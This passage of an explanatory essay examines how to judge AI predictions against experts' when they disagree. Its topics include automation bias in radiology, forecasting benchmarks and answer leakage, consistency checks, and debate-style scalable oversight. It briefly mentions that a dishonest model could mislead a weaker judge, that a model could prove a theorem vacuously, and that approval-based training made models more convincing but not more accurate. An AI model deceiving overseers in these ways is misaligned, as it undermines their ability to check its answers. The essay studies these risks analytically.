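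The trial is the strongest medical evidence here for using AI, but it isn't evidence for deferring to it, because radiologists read every mammogram and decided which women to call back. Radiologists with the program did at least about as well as pairs of radiologists without it. The results don't show who was right when a radiologist and the program disagreed.

### When the model is wrong and doctors follow it

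Keeping a radiologist in charge helps only if she can reject the program's mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favor a machine's suggestions and neglect checks that might contradict them. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the inexperienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

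In a later experiment, experience gave better protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, 63.3% of the inexperienced readers' ratings were "normal" without the marks, but only 23.3% were with them. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 such ratings, so the result for very experienced readers could easily change in a larger study. The review of imaging tools also describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

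In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI program's output. Some said it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the program was the main reason. A trainee who looks again and sees a lump has confirmed the program's finding herself, but one who is more confident only because she trusts the program has added no evidence, even though the record now shows two confident judgments instead of one.

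Automation bias therefore also keeps disputes out of the record. Suppose a program is wrong on 100 mammograms, and radiologists working alone would read 80 of them correctly. The record would then show 80 disagreements in which the radiologists were right. If they see the program's answer first and get only 20 right, 60 of those disagreements become shared errors, with no dispute to draw attention to them. Doctors could preserve the disputes by writing down a first judgment in private, as with hurricane forecasts, and adding their reasons for any later change.

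## How have language models fared against experts on research results, events and proofs?

Researchers can test predictions about experiments by hiding the result of one that has already been run and asking specialists and a language model to predict it. The predictions can't affect the result, which avoids a problem in medicine, where treatment can change the outcome being predicted. In these tests, language models have usually been about as accurate as specialists, and sometimes much more accurate. Few of the studies report who was right when the two disagreed, although their figures allow some estimates.

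### Picking the real result

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test with 200 items, each based on an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result. Fifteen language models and 171 other neuroscientists then had to pick the published version.

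The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time and the models 81.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on each item were counted. Every model, all now long out of date, beat the human average.

Luo and colleagues didn't report how often the models were right when they disagreed with the neuroscientists, but they found that people and models tended to get different items wrong. Item difficulty correlated at only 0.15 between people and a model, compared with 0.75 between two models. If people's and models' errors were fully independent, a typical model would be right in about 72% of its disagreements with a typical neuroscientist. The slight correlation would raise that share a little, leaving the neuroscientist right in about one disagreement in four.

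The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts, which would have let them recognize the results instead of predicting them. They found none, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract too, not just noticing which version someone had edited.

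It is unclear how they used it. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. Such a model is very unlikely to have reasoned from the methods to the result as a neuroscientist would. That makes it harder to predict what other questions the model would be good at, though it doesn't make its answers less accurate.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined neuroscientists' answers with those of three models on 100 similar items. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models alone were more accurate than the people alone. The gain was reliable only when the researchers gave more weight to confident answers. They deliberately chose models that weren't too far ahead of people, because a person has less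 to add to a much more accurate model.

### Which of two ideas will work

Researchers more often have to choose between two untested ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, and the test results showing which worked better. They trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. For comparison, 25 specialists judged 45 pairs about language models, with five voting on each pair.

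Of 45 pairs, the specialists' majority was right on 22 (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The difference is seven pairs, which Wen and colleagues call a large margin. The system was right in 59% to 100% of the disagreements, depending on how many pairs both got wrong. If the errors were independent, the system was right on 15 of about 23 disagreements. A fair coin tossed 23 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

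The specialists' poor result is more striking than the system's lead. Most of them had published on the topic they were judging, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair, yet their vote was no better than chance. Math-heavy ideas that failed in practice often misled them. Even counting only the best specialist on each topic, whom the researchers picked after seeing the scores, would have raised the total to just 27 of 45.

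The system was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which also covered other areas of AI. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects, where it can't have drawn on published results. No specialists made predictions about those 33.

Without the extra training, the language models of the time did no better than guessing, but that has probably changed. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes and the weakest model, Kimi K3, for 69%. All five underestimated the size of the larger effects. The models could see the code for each change, which made the task different from Wen's, and the researchers didn't ask human experts for predictions.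 The results show that models have some skill at this task, but they aren't grounds for preferring a model to a specialist who disagrees.

### Where the two sides come out even

On some research questions, models have had no clear lead over experts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. One experiment can't show whether experts or models would forecast the next one better, but the difference between the two models shows how quickly findings about language models can go out of date.

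*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), covers a much wider range of science than BrainBench, with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. More than half ask for a number or an explanation, so guessing helps less than on BrainBench. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, while specialists answering questions from their own subfields got about 20% right. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since had successors.

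The specialists' one large advantage was knowing which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to work out each answer without running the experiment, and they got about 5% right among the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% among those they rated most feasible. The models gave the same kind of rating, but their accuracy was around 20% whatever rating they gave.

If a specialist says that a result follows from well-established principles and a model predicts something else, the 80% figure is a good reason to side with the specialist. An objection from a specialist who admits to guessing is very little reason to doubt the model. A manager who looked only at the averages would miss this difference and conclude that it hardly matters whom she asks.

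### Scoring forecasts of events

Forecasters of elections, wars and prices usually give probabilities, and researchers grade them with the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. When pump 14 seized, the program's 80% forecast scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the engineers had put the chance at 10%, they would have scored 0.81. If the pump had kept running, the program would have scored 0.64 and the engineers 0.01.

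A forecaster gets the best (lowest) average score by stating what she believes. If she thinks an event has an 80% chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 if she says 100% to sound decisive and 0.25 if she says 50% to be safe.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares models with people on questions about future events. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports the early scores from 2024 shown in the table. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The last column shows how confident a well-calibrated forecaster who is equally sure of every answer would have to be to get each score.

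| Forecaster | Brier score | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 89% |
| General public | 0.121 | 86% |
| Best model, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.122 | 86% |
| Best model, not shown it | 0.136 | 84% |
| Anyone who always says 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

In 2024, the best language models were slightly behind the public and well behind the superforecasters. Even that comparison overstates the skill of the model that saw the crowd's forecast, because it could score about as well as the crowd by copying it. Combining models helped in another early test, in which twelve language models together were statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

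Models have improved since then. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, cites recent work by the Forecasting Research Institute and writes that AI has been forecasting geopolitical events better than humans. She doesn't say whether those humans were superforecasters. This matters because in 2024 superforecasters outperformed the public by much more than the public outperformed the models.

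In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast soccer matches two hours before kickoff. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so giving each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' final odds, with their profit margin removed, scored 0.498.

Tying with the bookmakers is impressive because their odds combine the judgments of many people with money at stake. But the models could look up information for these forecasts. If they could see the odds, they could have tied by copying them, without ever disagreeing with the bookmakers. The seven models' probabilities were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging all seven improved on the typical model by less than 0.005, so someone who doubts one model's forecast will learn little by asking another.

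Betting profits come closer to measuring how accurate a forecaster is when it disagrees with others. A bettor has no reason to bet unless she disagrees with the market's price, and she profits only if she is right often enough to cover her losses. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes PolyBench, which tested seven language models on about 38,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Only two made money. A model can have a good Brier score and still lose money if most of its accuracy comes from questions on which everyone agrees.

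### When the answer leaks

Forecasting tests are faster and cheaper when they use past events, but the model may then have access to the outcome. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* distinguishes two kinds of leak. In *temporal leakage*, the model's training data include text from after the event. In *retrieval leakage*, a background search returns a page that reveals the outcome, such as an old article updated after the event. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't solve the problem, because language models are bad at simulating ignorance.

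Even a small leak of answers to a model can badly distort the record of its disagreements with experts. Suppose experts and a model each get 20 of 100 yes/no questions wrong, and 10 of those errors are the same. They disagree on 20 questions, and the model is right on half. If the answers to a random fifth of the questions leak to the model, its overall accuracy rises only from 80% to 84%, which is unlikely to look suspicious, but it is now right in 12 of the 20 disagreements. The leaked cases are also likely to include the most striking ones, because a model with access to the outcome of a surprising event will appear to predict it when no expert did.

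Vivalt took unusual care to prevent this. She asked models to forecast the effects of economic programs from the plans that researchers had registered before their studies. She used only studies whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs, and searched the web for earlier disclosures. The models had no access to search and could flag any result they remembered. They flagged none in the 39 papers that passed these checks, but they did flag some in papers she had already excluded because their findings had come out earlier.

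This left 1,459 forecasts from 36 papers. On the most recent papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. If each forecast had simply been the average effect from the other papers, half would have been within 0.082. The comparison suggests that the model has real skill at predicting new results. But Vivalt didn't collect expert forecasts of the same effects, so it doesn't show whether the model or the experts would be right when they disagreed.

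Asking about events that haven't happened yet, as in the soccer study, removes the problem altogether. But researchers then have to wait, and by the time they have enough results, the model may be obsolete.

### A second look at the fact-checkers

In the cases so far, measurements and events settled the question. In fact-checking, the experts' verdict usually serves as the right answer, so an AI that contradicts it counts as wrong by definition. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) re-examined some of those verdicts in *NewsBench*, a test of how well AI systems answer questions about the news.

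The researchers built an AI judge that looks up claims and labels them true or false. When they scored it against the experts, it was much less reliable at identifying false claims than at confirming true ones. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, they found that the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in an identifiable way. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some were still in force.

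The 60% combines outright errors by the experts with claims that were merely ambiguous, so it is not the judge's disagreement accuracy. The experts had been told to call a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it and to call ambiguous claims true, so on those claims they had followed the rules and the judge had not. The review also covered only disputes in which the experts called a claim true and the judge called it false. The experts may have been right more often in the reverse case.

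The review does show that the original labels were a poor standard. The experts often disagreed about which claims were true, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" was accurate. A low score for the judge could therefore reflect mistakes or a more literal reading of claims than people use. The researchers work at the company that built the judge, so a review by outsiders who couldn't see which verdict came from which side would be more convincing.

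### What a proof can settle

Mathematicians can sometimes settle a dispute without waiting for an event or appointing a more senior judge. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, a computer search found that four are enough:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can check this, so nobody has to defer to the computer to accept that Euler was wrong.

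Most mathematical claims need a long proof, and a reader who can't follow it has to trust someone else's judgment. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, can do much of the checking. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The test is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, so the author's track record doesn't matter.

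People still have to check that the formal theorem means what its author claims. A model might announce a proof that every object of a certain kind has some useful property, but formally define that kind so strictly that no such object exists. The proof assistant will accept the proof, because a statement about all members of an empty set is true. A specialist could catch the mistake by reading the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

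A proof that nobody has put into formal language is weaker evidence than a formalized one. The model's claim remains unsettled until specialists have worked through the proof, and their approval is an expert judgment that can be wrong. A model can also write proofs much faster than people can read them, so the number it has produced is a poor guide to how many are correct.

Whether a correct proof shows that the experts were wrong, and about what, depends on what they doubted. If they thought the theorem was false, they were wrong about the mathematics. If they thought it was true but too hard to prove with known methods, they were wrong only about the difficulty. If they said that a particular step didn't follow, a different proof of the same theorem wouldn't show that they were wrong. A failed proof doesn't settle the original question either, since the theorem may still be true.

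## Can a right judgment be told from a wrong one before the result?

A right judgment can be only partly told from a wrong one before the result. Few contested judgments come with a proof that a computer can check, and the manager has to decide about pump 14 well before day nineteen. Until then, she can look at how confident the program is, whether its answers contradict each other, whether an expert can learn its way of judging, and how its answer holds up when another program argues against it. A contradiction proves that the program is wrong somewhere, while the other signs only change the odds. Some mistakes produce none of these signs.

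### Confidence in disputed cases

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be far too confident in the predictions that experts dispute. Suppose the pump program predicts 1,000 failures, each with 90% confidence, and the engineers object to 200 of the predictions.

| | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers object | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Engineers don't object | 800 | 770 | 96% |
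| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The program's 90% confidence is 25 points too high when the engineers object and 6 points too low when they don't, and the two errors cancel out across all the predictions. The program calculated the 90% correctly from the sensor data, but it never received the engineers' objections, which are further evidence. The engineers objected to 70 of the 100 wrong predictions but only 130 of the 900 right ones, so an objection is nearly five times as likely when the program is wrong. An objection therefore reduces the odds that the program is right from 9 to 1 to a little under 2 to 1.

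If the engineers objected at random, the program would also be right in 90% of the disputes. The drop to 65% therefore measures how informative their objections are. The manager should still expect the program to be right, but the lower figure may change her decision. If replacing a pump pays off only when the chance of failure is above 80%, she should replace it at 90% but not at 65%.

She can find the 65% only by counting past disputes separately, because a calibration test that pools all of a model's forecasts can't reveal it. AlphaFold's confidence score and the share of WeatherNext's ensemble that forecast Melissa as a Category 5 hurricane have the same limit, since neither includes what an experimenter or a forecaster knows.

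In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, how confident two language models were in disputes with each other. Each model rated its confidence as high, medium or low, which the researchers counted as 75%, 50% and 25%. They then calculated the average squared error, as in a Brier score, separately for right and wrong answers. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model that now has successors, scored about 0.07 when right and 0.54 when wrong. It must have reported high confidence at least nine times in ten whether it was right or wrong, so its confidence was almost useless for telling which of its answers were right.

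Jiang and colleagues describe the models as well calibrated when they kept the right answer or switched to it. But scoring right answers separately makes any model that always expresses high confidence look well calibrated on them.

### Contradictions in a model's own answers

The manager can also test the program by asking it a related question. If it puts the chance that pump 14 fails within thirty days at 80% and within sixty days at 70%, at least one figure is wrong, because a pump that fails within thirty days has also failed within sixty. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method:

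1. Find questions whose true answers must stand in a certain relation, even if nobody knows the answers.
2. Ask the model each question separately.
3. If its answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

They tried it on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. Nobody can say exactly how good most chess positions are, but some pairs of positions must be equally good. For example, turning the board 90 degrees changes nothing if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often its scores for such pairs differed when it searched 400 nodes, or positions, for each evaluation.

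| What changed | Positions tested | Scores differed by over 0.05 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.05 equals only 2.5 percentage points in the expected result, so most of these failures are harmless. But Leela also made about 180 errors of 0.5, or 25 points, on the rotated boards. Those boards were synthetic and had no pawns, and such positions are rare in games between masters. The other three checks used positions from a database of games.

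In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. When the researchers played the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. The move had given White a chance to checkmate, so the first estimate was clearly wrong.

Searching eight times as many nodes cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, so each doubling removed roughly a third to a half of them. Fluri and colleagues also used a program to look for boards that Leela would score inconsistently, and it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. KataGo's rings were also rare until someone looked for them.

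Passing a consistency check doesn't prove that a judgment is right, because a model can make the same mistake on every related question. An engine that scored every position as 0 would be consistent but useless. In a typical game against the ring attack, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. Its evaluation stayed level each time it played its preferred move, so it would have passed a check for consistency between moves while it was losing. The evaluation often dropped only one move before the capture.

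Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right, while two who agree may have made any number of mistakes. When two experts disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. So if the engineers and the program disagree about 260 of 1,000 pumps, at least one side must be wrong about 130 or more. The manager can know this before any pump fails, but she can't tell which side it is.

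#### Forecasts that can't all be true

Forecasts have many more logical relations to check. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Fluri and colleagues found that the two probabilities from GPT-4, now long out of date, missed 100% by more than 20 points on 11% of their questions. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, that share fell to 3%, but large differences between reworded versions of a question became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17%.

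The researchers also asked an older model, GPT-3.5, to make bail decisions from criminal records. In 5% of 1,560 cases, it denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the record worse. Nobody can check whether a jailed suspect would have committed another crime if released, but at least one of the two decisions must be wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of a contradiction by the profit it would guarantee to someone betting against the model. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the US presidency. A bettor can then pay 40 cents for a bet that the Democrats will lose and 40 cents for a bet that the Republicans will. At least one of the bets pays a dollar, so she gains 20 cents or more whoever wins. The betting market in the paper is slightly more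 complicated, but the principle is the same.

They compared this measure and a second, statistical one with the Brier scores of a range of language models. Models that contradicted themselves less tended to forecast better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, were less closely related to forecasting, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55.

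Some checks were much more informative than others. One check compares the chance of an event, the chance of a second event if the first happens, and the chance of both, which should be the product of the other two. Failures on this check correlated with forecasting errors at 0.69 to 0.92. A simpler check is whether the chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. For failures on that check, the correlation was as high as 0.67 on questions from forecasting sites but negative on questions that the researchers generated from news articles.

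These correlations could help someone choose between two forecasters before any results come in, but they don't show whether a particular forecast is right. In the pump example, the thirty-day figure may be too high or the sixty-day figure too low, and only the first possibility would support the engineers.

The signal also weakens if developers train a model to pass the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, that kind became less common, but the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A model can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

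### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An expert who can learn how a model judges can evaluate its method as well as its verdict. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether top chess players could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Nearly all of the researchers worked at DeepMind.

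Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal calculations. They didn't need to know in advance what a concept was or where to start looking for it, according to the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They kept the concepts that seemed both new to people and teachable, and turned positions that illustrated them into puzzles.

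Four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They solved the first puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher in the last phase than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. With so few puzzles, a gain of 6 points is only one or two more correct answers and could easily be luck, but a gain of 42 points is much harder to explain that way.

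However, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The gains therefore show that AlphaZero's choices follow a pattern people can learn, not that the choices are good. Most of them probably are good, given AlphaZero's strength, but that inference rests on its record. Someone who studied KataGo's evaluations of rings could learn to predict them very accurately, but would become worse at defending rings.

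Teaching human experts the idea behind an AI's judgment is useful because they can then test it. A grandmaster who understands an idea from AlphaZero can apply it to positions that AlphaZero never chose, look for a reply that defeats it, and check it with a different engine. Backgammon experts did something similar when they tried TD-Gammon's opening plays in tournaments after it rejected slotting.

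An expert's failure to learn an idea is weak evidence against it. In one case in the 2023 preprint, a lesson failed. The idea may have been wrong, but it may also have been too complicated to teach with a few puzzles.

### When two models argue before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to help people judge answers they can't check. Two models defend opposite answers, and a judge chooses between them. The researchers proposed this hoping that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A judge who can't follow the argument may still choose whichever side sounds better.

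Jiang and colleagues tested an alternative they call *disagreement resolution*, in which the models try to find the right answer together:

1. Each model gives its answer and its reasons.
2. Each reads the other's reasons and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have completed five rounds.
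5. The judge reads the whole exchange and gives a final answer.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly from science and other academic subjects, that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker language models. The table gives the average percentage of right answers for each pair of models.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
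|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Judge after reading separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 |
| More accurate model alone | 64.4 | 64.9 |

Across both pairs, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after a debate, which is no better than choosing between the two models' answers by coin toss. On the hardest questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the judges did worse than chance in every debate condition, getting 33% to 44% right.

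The last row of the table shows the disagreement accuracy of the better model in each pair. Always following that model would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution did. This favors the record view, provided the judge knows which model has the better record on questions of this kind. Discussion can still help, since it improved on the better model with the second pair, though not with the first.

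The models mislead the judge when they agree on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ended up agreeing on 365 of their 367 questions, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer 363 times. But the judge was right on only about 59% of the questions. So on about four questions in ten, one model started with the right answer, but both supported the wrong one after the discussion. On Humanity's Last Exam, this happened on about six questions in ten.

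The judge could have read the original disagreement in the transcript but almost never used it to reject the final answer. A weak judge is very likely to accept an answer that two stronger models agree on. But if one model simply deferred to the other, its agreement adds no evidence. The judge would make better use of the transcript by checking the step that made the model change its answer, ideally with a calculation or a source that neither model supplied.

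In a comparison using the first pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but did about 3 points worse than debate with the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to answer correctly, but a dishonest model could mislead the judge under either method. The judges were language models, so people might resist a false agreement either more or less often than these judges did.

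### Choosing when to ask a person

The manager could try to learn which cases to hand to the engineers instead of always following the same side. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to decide, case by case, whether to use the model's answer or pass the case to a person. The system learns from past cases in which the model, the person or both made mistakes. It might learn, for instance, that people are better than Claude at choosing between two nearly identical chatbot replies. But it needs results from similar past cases, so developers can't train it on questions that no result has ever settled.

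In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) show why reviewing the cases where a model and an expert would disagree most can waste the expert's time. They studied which aspects of a scientific paper to send to a human reviewer when a language model has already scored all of them.

Suppose the model's score for clarity is always 3 points higher than the reviewer's. The disagreement is large, but the reviewer's score adds nothing, because you can calculate it by subtracting 3 from the model's. For rigor, suppose the model gives every paper a 6, while the reviewer gives half of them a 4 and half an 8. The disagreement is only 2 points, but the model's score contains no information about which papers are rigorous, so the reviewer's time is better spent on rigor.

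Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the aspects add up to the overall score in a linear way, Tan and colleagues derive a rule for a single aspect:

value of asking = (relevance)² × (variance in the human scores that the AI scores don't explain)

Relevance here means how much the unexplained part of the human score affects the final result. An aspect that doesn't affect the overall score isn't worth asking about, no matter how unpredictable the reviewer's opinion of it is.

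The researchers tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, with each paper assessed on ten aspects such as clarity and originality. They predicted each paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. The average error was about 0.70 points using GPT-5 mini's scores alone and 0.481 using human judgments of all ten aspects. Adding human judgments of three well-chosen aspects to the model's scores reduced the error to 0.475.

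Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement worked much worse than the rule. With two human judgments per paper, its average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher, so it was not much better than choosing aspects at random. When the rule could select three aspects, it selected the rigor of the claims, originality and significance for every paper. A conference could have written that list without a learned system, although not every plausible list would have worked as well.

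This test used existing reviews instead of asking reviewers to take part. A language model extracted the human judgments of each aspect from those reviews, and in the main test the same reviews supplied the scores that the researchers were trying to predict. When the researchers predicted other reviewers' scores instead, the chosen aspects were still useful, though slightly less so. The test also predicted the reviewers' opinion, not whether the paper's findings later held up, so the reviewers couldn't be wrong as a group. In a real dispute, the manager would need to know both how often the engineers are right and how often they would change the program's answer.

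The rule also overlooks anything rare. It never chose ethics for human review because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the human scores hardly varied. But an ethical problem, like Meehl's broken leg, can be rare and decisive. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always review such aspects, which adds one question per paper. They also recommend a full human review of a random sample of papers, since the model's mistakes on the other aspects would otherwise go unnoticed.

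## Does a good record justify trust where no result will come?

A good record justifies trust on a question that no result will settle only if the question resembles those in the record. A model's accuracy can drop sharply when the questions change. The manager would face this problem if the supplier extended its program from pumps to buried water pipes. Suppose the program has been right in all 50 of its settled disputes with the engineers about pumps. It now rates one stretch of pipe as badly corroded, the engineers think the pipe is sound, and the company has no plans to dig it up. The supplier could argue:

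1. The program was right in most of the contested judgments that results have settled.
2. The unsettled judgments are similar to the settled ones in every way that matters.
3. So the program is probably right about the unsettled ones too.

The manager can test the first premise by counting. The second is harder to test, because she can't compare the program's errors in two groups of disputes when one group has no results.

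### What 50 successes prove

A clean record doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. A program that is wrong in 1% of such disputes would still get through 50 of them without an error about 60% of the time. One that is wrong in 10% would manage it about once in 200 attempts. Statisticians usually draw the line at the error rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.8%

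The 95% upper bound on the program's error rate is therefore about 6%. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who might think a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. To lower the bound to 1%, the program would need about 300 disputes without an error.

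The 6% is the highest plausible error rate, not the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as the expected rate in a cost calculation may lead to a worse decision. They recommend combining the record with whatever one knew beforehand. When the record contains no errors, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Two common assumptions meant to represent ignorance give a 1.9% and a 1.0% chance that the program's next judgment is wrong.

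The bound also assumes that the 50 disputes are independent. If they came from only five batches of pumps, and the program was always right or wrong about a whole batch, it has effectively had only five successes, and the bound rises to 45%. The manager can also calculate a bound for a subgroup. If ten of the disputes were about pumps with new bearings, the program could be wrong in up to 26% of disputes about such pumps.

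A record can also be clean because nobody looked hard for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The manager should ask the same questions about the inspector who decided that the program had been right.

Specially trained language models and human experts judged management pitches. In the 45 cases where only one side was right, the models were right 71% of the time, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 82%. This is enough to support the first premise for similar pitches.

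### Are the unsettled cases similar?

Sometimes it is easy to accept that cases without a result are similar to cases with one. The aircraft that measure hurricane winds can't reach many storms, so nobody learns exactly how strong those storms were. WeatherNext forecasts them in the same way as other storms, and the same physics applies. Its record on well-measured storms is therefore good evidence of how well it forecasts the rest. It may be somewhat less accurate on those, because aircraft data can also improve the estimate of current weather that a forecast starts from.

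The second premise is weaker for many of the tasks people give to language models. Game engines learn from the results of games and weather models from recorded weather, so their training penalizes a wrong judgment even if it looks convincing. Developers can also train language models on results, such as math problems with known answers. Where no results exist, they often train on human approval, which rewards answers that look right. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such training made models more convincing without making them more accurate. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots had the same problem. A model's record on math problems may therefore come from a kind of training it never received on the unsettled questions.

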